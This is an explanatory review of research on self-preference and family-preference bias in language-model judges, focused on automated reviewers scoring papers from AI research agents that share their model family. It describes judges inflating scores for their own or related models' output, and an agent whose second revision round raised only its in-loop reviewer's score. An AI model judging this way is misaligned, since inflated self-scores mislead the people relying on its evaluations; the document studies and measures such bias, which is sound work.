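# Self-preference bias when research agents and their automated reviewers share a model family

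## Research agents, automated reviewers and the meaning of self-preference

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to rate text that it wrote higher than the quality of the text warrants. It matters because developers now use language models as *judges*, which score texts or pick the better of two. Since 2024, several groups have built AI systems that write whole research papers, and an *automated reviewer*, a judge of papers, often gives the first verdict on them. The writer and reviewer may well come from the same *model family*, meaning one developer's line of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen. If models also prefer text written by other models in their family, the reviewer's score will be too high, and the bias can't be detected from the score alone.

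Self-preference is hard to measure because a high score from a same-family reviewer may reflect favouritism, a reviewer that is lenient with every paper, or a good paper.

### How a research agent produces a paper

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it is built on a language model, carries out at least one stage of research and picks its own next action within that stage. The agents that matter for automated review plan the research, run the experiments and write the paper. A well-known example is The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026).

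*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer agent from Google. It starts from a problem that a person supplies, in practice a published machine learning paper with its code. The agent lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes fixes and ranks them by novelty. It codes the top ideas, tries them on a small slice of the benchmark, and runs those that beat the old method on the full benchmark. It uses logs of successes and failures to develop the next batch of ideas, for up to four rounds. The agent then picks a winner and runs ablations, switching off parts of the method to see which of them produce the gain.

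After that, one component of the agent drafts a paper in conference format, and an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the draft and lists its faults. Other components run extra experiments to answer the criticisms and revise the text. A final reviewer decides whether the paper meets the standard of a leading conference, and can send the idea back for rework. The agent improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems, at an average cost of $3,765 per paper.

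Most of these components use Gemini 3.6 Flash, including the ones that write the first draft and review it. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code and revises the draft after each review. The writer and reviewer therefore share a model family in the first review. In later rounds, Gemini reviews a paper that Claude has partly rewritten, so it is no longer obvious which family the "writer" belongs to.

### Three uses of a review score

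A research agent can use a review score to choose among its own drafts. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns notes and experiment logs into a manuscript, then revises it in response to simulated reviews. It keeps a revision if the overall score rises, or if the score ties and the sub-scores do not fall on balance. After any drop, it restores the previous version and stops.

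Constant favouritism does little harm when a reviewer compares drafts by the same agent. Suppose a reviewer adds 0.3 to every paper from its own model family. A draft worth 6.1 scores 6.4 and a revision worth 6.5 scores 6.8, so the revision still ranks higher. The bonus cancels out because both drafts receive it. It would not cancel out if the drafts came from different families, or if the bonus grew as the prose came to resemble the reviewer's own. In the second case, a revision could rank higher just because its wording changed.

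Thresholds are more exposed to self-preference bias. ScientistTwo also uses the review score as a stopping rule, ending the cycle of review and revision when the score reaches 8 out of 10 or after two rounds. If self-preference adds 0.3 to the score, a draft worth 7.7 passes, and the agent doesn't run the experiments that might have raised it to an 8 without the bonus.

Nam and colleagues also scored their papers with a second automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the loop. On 49 papers, the in-loop reviewer's average rose from 5.2 for first drafts to 6.9 after one round of revision and 7.6 after two. The outside reviewer's average went from 5.6 to 5.8 and then 5.7. The first round seems to have improved the papers, since the share that the outside reviewer would accept rose from 49% to 73.5%. The second round raised only the in-loop reviewer's score,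 which the agent was using to guide its revisions. These results don't demonstrate family preference, because an agent that answers one reviewer's complaints will tend to satisfy that reviewer, whichever model families are involved.

Developers also use review scores to report how good their system is. In *PaperClaw* (2026), a Claude model rates papers from that system and its rivals on a ten-point scale, with the systems' names hidden. Hiding the names removes an obvious cue but does not change the prose, so a constant bonus for Claude's writing would still raise the scores of systems that wrote with Claude. The bonus would not cancel out in the comparison, because only some systems would receive it.

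Even a small self-preference bias can matter when models' scores are close. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer questions and grade one another, and most of the average grades fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were 0.02 apart, a gap about as large as the measured bias.

The choice of reviewer can reverse the main comparison between machine and human papers. ScholarPeer gave an average of 7.6 to ScientistTwo's papers on problems from the ICML 2026 conference and 6.9 to the human papers that posed those problems. The Stanford reviewer gave ScientistTwo's papers 5.7 and the human papers 6.1.

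### What can lie behind a high score

The simplest explanation for a model's high scores for its own work is that the work is good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored selections that they and other models had made. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 gave their own selections high scores, but the other judges also scored those selections highly, so part of the apparent self-preference reflected the quality of the selections. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier measurements and proposes subtracting a trusted "gold" judgment from the judge's score before looking for bias.

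*Leniency* is a judge's tendency to score everything high, whoever wrote it. It varies widely between automated reviewers. Song and colleagues ran two of them on the same 100 human-written ICLR 2025 papers. The reviewer from The AI Scientist's pipeline gave an average score of 5.81, and ScholarPeer gave 7.48. A gap between a score from one and a score from the other therefore mostly reflects the difference between the reviewers.

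A *general preference for machine-written text* is a judge's tendency to favor text by any language model, whatever its family, over human text. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), judges preferred machine summaries to human ones even when the machine was a model with only a billion parameters. This tendency is easy to mistake for self-preference, because a judge that favors all machine-written text also favors its own.

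In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) to separate models' preference for their own text from a general preference for machine-written text. Five models wrote descriptions of products, papers and films, and the same five chose between each description and a human-written one. All five favoured machine text. On products, they chose GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Models favoured their own descriptions by an additional 1.9 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The design would almost certainly have detected an additional preference of five points.

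A judge shows *self-preference* in the strict sense when it rates its own output above its quality and none of the other explanations accounts for the excess. *Family preference* is the same bias towards other models in the judge's family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate the two separately, so a judge's ratings of its own answers don't affect the estimate of family preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) never let a judge see its own output, so they measure only family preference.

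For papers, the distinction between a model favoring its own text and favoring its family's text is blurry, because an agent may use several models from one family and the reviewer may be a newer version of the writer. The practical quantity to measure is the *same-family lift*, the extra score a text gets from a judge of its own family after controlling for the text's quality and the judge's leniency.

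Some apparent favouritism has nothing to do with authorship. A judge that cannot answer a question may vote for its own wrong answer, but it might have voted for another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) checked earlier findings against how a judge votes when the answer belongs to another model, and only 51% of the examples stayed statistically significant.

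### Splitting a score into parts

Researchers usually separate these influences with an additive model. It treats the average score that a reviewer gives to a writer's papers as a sum:

score = average + reviewer leniency + paper quality + reviewer–writer interaction

The average is the mean score over the whole table of reviewers and writers. Leniency is how far a reviewer's scores are above or below that mean on average, and quality is the same measure for a writer's papers. The interaction is the remainder, which depends on who reviews whom. The same-family lift is the mean score of pairings where reviewer and writer share a family, minus the mean of all other pairings. Żatuchin uses this calculation, and Awuni and colleagues derive a formal estimator from the same sum for panels of judges that pick winners.

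An invented example with two families shows how it works.

| Invented scores | Papers by A | Papers by B | Reviewer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Reviewer B | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Papers' mean | 6.35 | 5.75 | 6.05 |

To a casual reader comparing the scores in each row, Reviewer A seems badly biased towards its own family, which it scores 0.8 higher than the other, and Reviewer B seems biased against its own, which it scores 0.4 lower.

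Both impressions are mostly wrong. The reviewers' means differ by 0.7, which is how much more lenient A is than B. The papers' means differ by 0.6, and because both reviewers score A's papers higher, that difference is the quality gap. The matched pairings average (6.8 + 5.5) / 2 = 6.15 and the mismatched ones (6.0 + 5.9) / 2 = 5.95, so the average same-family lift is 0.2. A's apparent bias of 0.8 is the quality gap plus the lift (0.6 + 0.2), and B's apparent bias of −0.4 is the lift minus the quality gap (0.2 − 0.6).

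Comparing the two reviewers on the same papers can still mislead a casual reader. Reviewer A scores A's papers 0.9 higher than reviewer B does, but 0.7 of that gap is A's leniency and 0.2 is the lift.

However, the lift of 0.2 is an average, and we cannot tell from the table's four numbers how much each reviewer contributes to it. Each reviewer may add 0.2 to its own family's scores, but the table would be the same if reviewer A added 0.4, reviewer B added nothing, and the real quality gap were 0.4.

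The same interaction can also appear without any favouritism if reviewer B uses a narrower range of scores, so that every difference in quality becomes half the difference that A would report. Reviewers do vary in this way. In the data of Song and colleagues, the stricter of the two reviewers scored the human ICLR papers 2.59 points above papers that a single model call had written from the same material, while ScholarPeer scored them only 1.13 points above. The plain additive model doesn't account for differences in range, so they can look like an interaction. The model that Spiliopoulou and colleagues fit accounts for them by giving each judge its own sensitivity to quality, with human scores as a proxy for quality.

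### What an ideal experiment would need

Resolving the ambiguities in the invented table would take an experiment with more than two reviewer families and several writer families. The gap between the scores that a reviewer from family C gives to A's and B's papers helps to show whether A's reviewer, B's or both are inflating scores for their own family. Several writer families help to separate self-preference from a narrow scoring range, because a reviewer with a narrow range compresses the differences among all papers, while one that favours its own family gives unusually high scores only to that family's papers.

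Every reviewer should score papers from every writer. If each family reviews only its own papers, a study cannot distinguish a reviewer's general leniency from favouritism towards its own family, however many papers it includes. Ideally, the study also includes more than one model from each family, so that it can separate a reviewer's bonus for its own text from its bonus for text by other models in its family.

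The number of models matters more than the number of trials. Żatuchin calculates that a study with five models and 3,000 trials per pairing would detect a five-point bonus 85% of the time, while one with eight models and 200 trials per pairing would detect it 86% of the time. This is because much of the noise comes from differences between pairings, which running more trials of each pairing does not reduce.

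Even with a full table, the additive model treats whatever all the reviewers agree on as quality, including a shared preference for machine prose or for one family's polish. Separating such a preference from quality requires human-written papers among the entries and a measure of quality from outside the panel. That measure can be a *human anchor*, meaning human scores or decisions used to calibrate or check the reviewer, or a set of errors whose location the experimenter already knows.

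Human anchors are also imperfect. The two annotators whom Awuni and colleagues relied on agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, even though they were comparing short answers rather than whole papers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues add that people and automated judges may have different preferences. If a judge favors long answers more than people do, its self-preference may look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whether its own answers are long.

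Cost is the other obstacle. At ScientistTwo's price, generating fifty papers from each of four model families would cost about $750,000, not including reviews. A cheaper study could follow Song and colleagues, who reconstructed idea summaries and experiment logs from 200 published papers and had each system write from the same material. Their own system took about 40 minutes per paper. Because every family would report the same findings, the papers would differ only in their writing. The study could therefore show whether reviewers favour their own family's prose, but not whether they favour its ideas.

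## Judges that score their own answers

Most experiments on self-preference use short texts, such as news summaries or answers to chat questions, because models can write and judge thousands of them cheaply. These texts are very different from paper reviews, but researchers used them to work out what might cause the bias and how easily other effects can be mistaken for it.

### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They use "recognise" to mean only that a model can pick out its own output, without claiming that it has a concept of itself. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that include human-written summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 summarise them too.

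The same three models served as judges. In the main test, a judge received an article and two summaries, one of them its own, with no names attached. The researchers asked either which summary was better or which one the judge had written. They recorded the probability the judge gave each option and averaged it over both orders of presentation, because the judges were sensitive to order. When the summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

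GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by other models and humans with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could recognize its own summaries only when the alternative was written by a human. All three judges preferred their own summaries, most strongly over human-written ones.

The study had no ratings of the summaries' actual quality, but the scores contain indirect evidence of bias. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed on quality, for example, the rate at which GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's and the rate at which GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's would add up to 1. The rates added up to more than 1 for every pair of models, so on at least some articles both judges preferred their own work. Like the lift in the earlier two-reviewer table, the excess over 1 can't show how much each judge contributes.

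To test whether recognition drives preference, the researchers changed how well the models recognised their own writing by *fine-tuning* them (training a finished model further on a small set of examples). After fine-tuning on 500 articles with the question "which one did you write?", GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Training on one news collection also shifted preferences on the other.

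Panickssery and colleagues tested two other explanations for the linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. Judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models wrote before fine-tuning, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning made the summaries better and therefore easier to recognise. To check whether any fine-tuning might have changed the models' preferences, the researchers also trained models on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer, had more vowels or was easier to read. These models fell on the same line as the others.

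Panickssery and colleagues take this last result as support for the claim that self-recognition causes self-preference, since preference followed recognition however they changed it. But a model trained to pick the longer summary may keep using length both to identify its own text and to choose the better one, in which case length would explain the correlation. They reply that a model that identifies its own text by length still recognises it. That is fair, but recognition may add nothing if the judge simply favours features that its own text happens to have. They say their experiments support the causal claim without fully validating it.

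### Predictability

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can run a finished text through the same model and read off the probability of each token. *Perplexity* turns these probabilities into one number for a text of N tokens:

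perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token, given everything before it) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1, while a perplexity of 20 means its uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model chose tokens to which it gave high probability.

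Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Eight models whose answers appear in the data acted as judges. The researchers measured each judge's bias as the difference between how often it agreed with the human voters when they chose its answer and how often it agreed when they chose the rival's. GPT-4 had the largest bias, at 0.520, agreeing with 94.5% of the votes in its favour and 42.5% of the votes against it. Three of the weaker models had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

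The figure of 0.520 is hard to interpret because human votes are noisy and GPT-4 was much stronger than most of its rivals. If GPT-4's answer were truly better in 95% of pairs and voters erred one time in ten, they would choose the rival in 14% of pairs, close to the 12% in the data, and about two-thirds of those votes would be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and only 32% of the votes against it, giving it a measured bias of 0.67, higher than GPT-4's.

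For six of the judges, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity (lower perplexity means more predictable text). Four of the six favored the more predictable answer more strongly than human voters did. The researchers then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers, so authorship seemed to have no effect on their choices beyond predictability.

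The main weakness is that Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they could not test their explanation on the judge with the largest bias. They ran Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favored predictable answers more than people did. But the Arena data contains no human votes on those models' own answers, so the comparison does not measure their self-preference.

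A reviewer that favours only text it recognises as its own might be harmless once a different model writes the paper, but one that favours predictable prose would also reward papers by related models, and perhaps human papers that a language model had polished. Awuni and colleagues later added a predictability measure to their estimates of family preference.

### Answers that deserve to win

Neither study shows that the judges were wrong to prefer their own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, addressed this with questions that have checkable answers: 500 maths problems, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and programming tasks where the code either passes its tests or fails. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, ranging from a one-billion-parameter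 Llama to GPT-4o. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

Models that were better at the tasks were also better judges, and they chose their own answers more often. Most of this preference was justified. For pairs with exactly one correct answer, Chen and colleagues counted how often a judge that picked its own answer was right. On the maths problems the share was 97% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95% for the Llama 70B model. On the other two tasks it was between 81% and 89%.

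The results look much worse if we count only the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of these pairs on maths and 73% on factual knowledge. Stronger models generally did worse on this measure, which Chen and colleagues call harmful self-preference.

The two findings are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer, and its own answer is correct in 90. If it picks its own answer in 88 of those 90 pairs and in 8 of the other 10, then 92% of its votes for itself are correct, but it also votes for itself in 80% of the cases where it shouldn't. An automated reviewer is in the same position as the judge in those 10 pairs whenever it reads a paper containing an error that its own model would have made.

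Because open-ended tasks have no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* uses the majority verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as its gold judgment. It takes the share of contests that the judge's own answers win according to the judge and subtracts the share they win under the gold judgment. As a check, human annotators compared answers to 100 prompts. They agreed with the gold verdict on 74% of the prompts, and the two overall win rates were close, at 63% and 66%.

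The correction can change the sign of the result. The gold judges gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen as judge gave them 52.3%, so if anything it underrated its own answers, though it would appear to favour them slightly if compared only with the Llama judge, which gave them 50.0%.

Large models had much less bias than small ones on this measure. Qwen2.5's bias was 41.7 percentage points at half a billion parameters and 2.1 points at 14 billion. But a weak judge can score high here without favouring its own answers. If it picks at random, its own answers win 50% of the time, and if the gold judges pick them 8% of the time, the measured bias is 42 points. So this result may not contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that harmful self-preference was worst in the largest models.

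### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this problem. They took cases where a judge's answer was worse than a rival's and found another model whose answer to the same question had also lost to that rival. They then asked the judge to compare the rival's answer with this substitute. They count as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge gives its own losing answer compared with the substitute.

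They applied the control to the data or methods of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *Beyond the Surface*. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and in 44% of the experiments the excess was zero or negative. The judges' votes were about as uncertain when they judged the substitute as when they judged themselves, which suggests that question difficulty accounts for many of the votes.

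The results for Qwen2.5 on the open-ended questions from *Beyond the Surface* show how much the control changes:

| Qwen2.5 model, by parameters | Vote for its own losing answer | Surplus over the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
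| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model voted almost at random, whether the losing answer was its own or another model's. The largest seldom voted for a losing answer, but when it did, it favoured its own. The small models therefore look most biased in the raw figures and the large ones in the controlled figures, in line with Chen and colleagues. Large surpluses also remained on factual questions, at 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B.

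The founding study fared worse when Roytburg and colleagues reran its summarisation tasks with GPT-5 judging quality. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for the substitutes more often than for their own losing summaries, by 18 to 23 points. I wouldn't conclude that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries, though, because its substitutes came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. The control ensures only that both summaries lost to the same rival, so the newer model's summary may have lost by a smaller margin.

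The control may also remove too much for the purposes of automated review. If a judge prefers predictable prose, and the substitute is as predictable as the judge's own answer, subtracting one vote from the other cancels that preference, even though it would still affect an author whose paper competes with machine-written ones. However, leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family barely changed the results, so the control does not seem to be hiding a large family preference.

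In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the quality of the selections explained part of the apparent self-preference, and weak judges accounted for the rest. Two of the ten judges barely distinguished good selections from bad ones, and when the analysis excluded them, no positive self-preference remained on any scoring criterion.

### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

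Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 prompts, and two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers on a ten-point scale. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the harder cases into groups of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automated labels for 79.8% of pairs.

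Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a judge chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19% of pairs against a baseline of 42%. Seventeen of the twenty differences were statistically significant.

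Stronger models were not reliably fairer, so a developer can't ensure a fair reviewer by choosing a capable one. Yang and colleagues found no clear linear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. When two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points, thirteen of the models they tested as judges picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three were close to neutral.

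I'm less convinced that the study isolates self-preference. Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove a judge's general preferences, such as favoring long answers. But they enter every pair of outside answers in the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge's verdict stays the same when the order changes, exactly one of the two entries counts, so the baseline is one half whatever the judge's preferences are. The baseline therefore corrects only for judges whose verdicts change with the order. If LongCat favors long answers and writes them, it will choose its own answers more often than the baseline even if authorship has no effect on its verdicts.

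Negative scores are ambiguous for the same reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may score its own answers harshly, or its standards may differ from those of GPT-5 and Gemini, whose scores determined which answers counted as equal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the two scoring models and that they did not separate self-preference from family preference.

### What is left in newer models

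The clearest recent evidence that some bias survives these objections comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a clinical search service. The models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers unnamed and in random order. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

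On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges favoured themselves, including those whose answers ranked among the worst. The gap was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the models ranked whole consultations with a simulated patient.

This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Every judge ranks the same answers, so their quality cancels out, and leniency has no effect because a ranking has only one first place. Random guessing can't explain the result either. A judge that ranks at random puts its own answer at position 4.5 on average, which ranks weak models too high and strong ones too low, but these errors would cancel out over all eight judges.

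The design can't rule out that a model writes and judges by the same standards. A model trained to value thorough caveats will put them in its answers and reward them in its rankings, and no doctors ranked the answers to check whether caveats deserved that reward. Shared standards would inflate a paper's score when its writer and reviewer had them in common, though it would be odd to call this favouritism.

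Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, left little room for differing standards. Their judges decided only whether an answer met a specific requirement, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test, and a program checked whether it did. The researchers divided how often a judge wrongly passed a failed requirement in its own output by how often it did so for models outside its family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

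On the coding tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. On simple writing instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and just two of the twelve were statistically significant. The figure of 20 needs some care because GPT-5 judged 97% of the coding requirements correctly, so the ratio compares small error rates. The mistakes in its own code may also be harder to spot than those in a weaker model's code, the same problem Roytburg and colleagues identified. Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty.

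They also found that self-preference on the writing instructions was much worse when a judge compared two answers than when it scored one answer at a time. Most of the experiments above use comparisons, while automated reviewers usually score a single paper, so the effects on papers could well be smaller.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

The most obvious remedy is to ask the judge to reason before its verdict, but the evidence for it is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that models trained to produce long chains of reasoning did best. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and found no consistent benefit. For Qwen2.5-14B on maths problems, the surplus rose from −2.8 points without reasoning to 18.4 points with it. Pombal and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting did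 not reduce self-preference on writing instructions.

Training data may matter more than reasoning. In *Beyond the Surface*, the developers' instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points when judging each other's answers. When the researchers instead trained both base models on the same conversations, the biases fell to 2.1 and 1.1 points. This fits the idea that a judge favours habits it acquired in training, but retraining is hardly practical for a lab that uses commercial models.

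Yang and colleagues changed the prompt instead. Their judge compared two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that won most of the five comparisons won overall. In four models that had favoured their own answers, this cut the bias by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Most of the gain came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the bias of the other three fell by less than a fifth on average.

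The method compares two texts, so it doesn't transfer directly to a reviewer that reads one paper. Yang and colleagues argue that separate scores for a single text are more vulnerable to bias, because one familiar stylistic cue can raise all of them at once. Conference-style review forms use separate scores like these.

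## Four model families judging one another

A reviewer from the writer's model family is often a different model, such as a newer or larger version. Experiments on whether models favour their own answers therefore cover only part of the problem, because a model could favour its own answers without favouring those of other models in its family. Awuni and colleagues designed their experiment to measure family preference separately, and their main contribution is a way to calculate it that removes the effect of answer quality.

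### The panel

The judges came from four families of models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each family includes a large judge, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, and a small one, with 7 to 9 billion. The main results come from the large judges.

The four model families answered 194 prompts from three public collections of chat tasks, which gives six pairs of answers per prompt. Each of the four judges saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The researchers averaged the scores from the two orders, so each answer got 0.5 if the judge changed its choice when the order changed.

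A judge's *support* for a family is the average of these results over all pairs that include that family. Support of 0.5 means that the family wins half the time. The two answers in each pair share one point, so every judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

### Comparing judges instead of answers

The corrected measure of family preference compares the support a family gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges. The uncorrected measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three families. On the uncorrected measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, at 0.160, and the Yi judge looks neutral, at −0.004.

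| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the other families | Naive lift | Support from the other three judges | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The additive model shows why the two measures disagree. Here it takes the form

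support = 0.5 + q + i

where q is the family's quality, meaning how far its average support from all four judges lies above 0.5, and i is the reviewer–writer interaction. Leniency drops out because every judge hands out the same total. Both q and i are deviations from an average. The four families' q values therefore add up to zero, and so do the i values along any row or column of the table of judges and families.

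Take one family and its own judge. The judge's support for its family is 0.5 + q + i. The q values of the other three families must add up to −q, and the judge's interactions with them must add up to −i, so its average support for them is 0.5 − (q + i)/3. Subtracting gives

naive lift = (q + i) + (q + i)/3 = 4/3 × (q + i)

A strong family therefore makes its own judge look biased, and a weak family hides its judge's bias.

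Now keep the family fixed and change the judge. All four judges face the same q. The other three judges' interactions with this family add up to −i, so their average support is 0.5 + q − i/3, and

corrected lift = (q + i) − (q − i/3) = 4/3 × i

The corrected lift excludes the quality term. Qwen's average support over all four judges was 0.563, so q is 0.063 and quality contributes 4/3 × 0.063 = 0.084 to its naive lift of 0.160, leaving a corrected lift of 0.076. Yi's average was 0.440, which lowers its naive lift by 0.080. Removing that effect raises its lift from −0.004 to 0.076, the same as Qwen's, although Qwen had looked the most biased judge and Yi the least.

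Across the four families, the correlation with ability, estimated from each family's wins and losses, was 0.95 for the naive lift and −0.24 for the corrected lift. Four data points are too few to conclude much from the second correlation, but the algebra doesn't depend on it.

On average, answers got 55.1% support from their own family's judge and 48.3% from the others, a lift of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The lift ranges from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

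### How much of a lift belongs to one judge

Every family can have a positive lift even if one judge is unbiased. When the Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges favour their own families, they give Llama fewer wins, so an unbiased Llama judge can appear to favour Llama by comparison.

The size of this effect can be calculated by assuming that the judges differ only in the bonus each gives its own family. A judge's bonus lowers each rival family's support by a third of that amount, because the rival meets the judge's family in one of its three pairs. Averaging over the three other judges divides by three again, so a family's lift equals its own judge's bonus plus one-ninth of the sum of the other judges' bonuses. The published lifts then imply bonuses of about 0.07 for Gemma, 0.06 each for Qwen and Yi, and 0.01 for Llama.

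Llama would have a lift of about 0.02 even if its own judge gave it no bonus, and that is well inside the confidence interval for its measured lift (0.007 to 0.060). The evidence for family preference is therefore good for three of the judges but weak for Llama.

### Judges that follow the order

Across the whole panel, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. For the Gemma judge, the figure was 78.8%. Random error alone can't produce rates this high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p, independently each time, contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma must have been responding to the order, and Awuni and colleagues estimate that it chose the first answer about 88% of the time.

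Averaging the two orders removes this habit from the lift, but it also counts every contradictory pair as a tie, even when the judge leaned towards its own family. The lift may therefore be too low. Among pairs with consistent verdicts it was 21.1 points, but that subset contains many more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma, so it isn't a fair estimate for the panel either.

The lift also depended on other choices, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 variants of the analysis. It fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge and was 4.6 points when the small judges replaced the large ones.

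The researchers also ran the small judges at higher numerical precision and got 6.6 points, which they present as a close match to the headline result. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the rerun changed the judges' size as well as their precision. Both runs also used the same answers. If the eight models in the panel wrote those answers, either the large or the small judges must have evaluated their own text, so one of the two runs mixes self-preference with family preference.

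### Quality and predictability

As a check on quality, human annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Two annotators agreed on 248 pairs that also had verdicts from all four judges. In a regression on these pairs, an answer's odds of winning were about 1.45 times as high when the judge came from its own family (a coefficient of 0.370). Adding the human verdict to the regression barely changed the coefficient, to 0.382.

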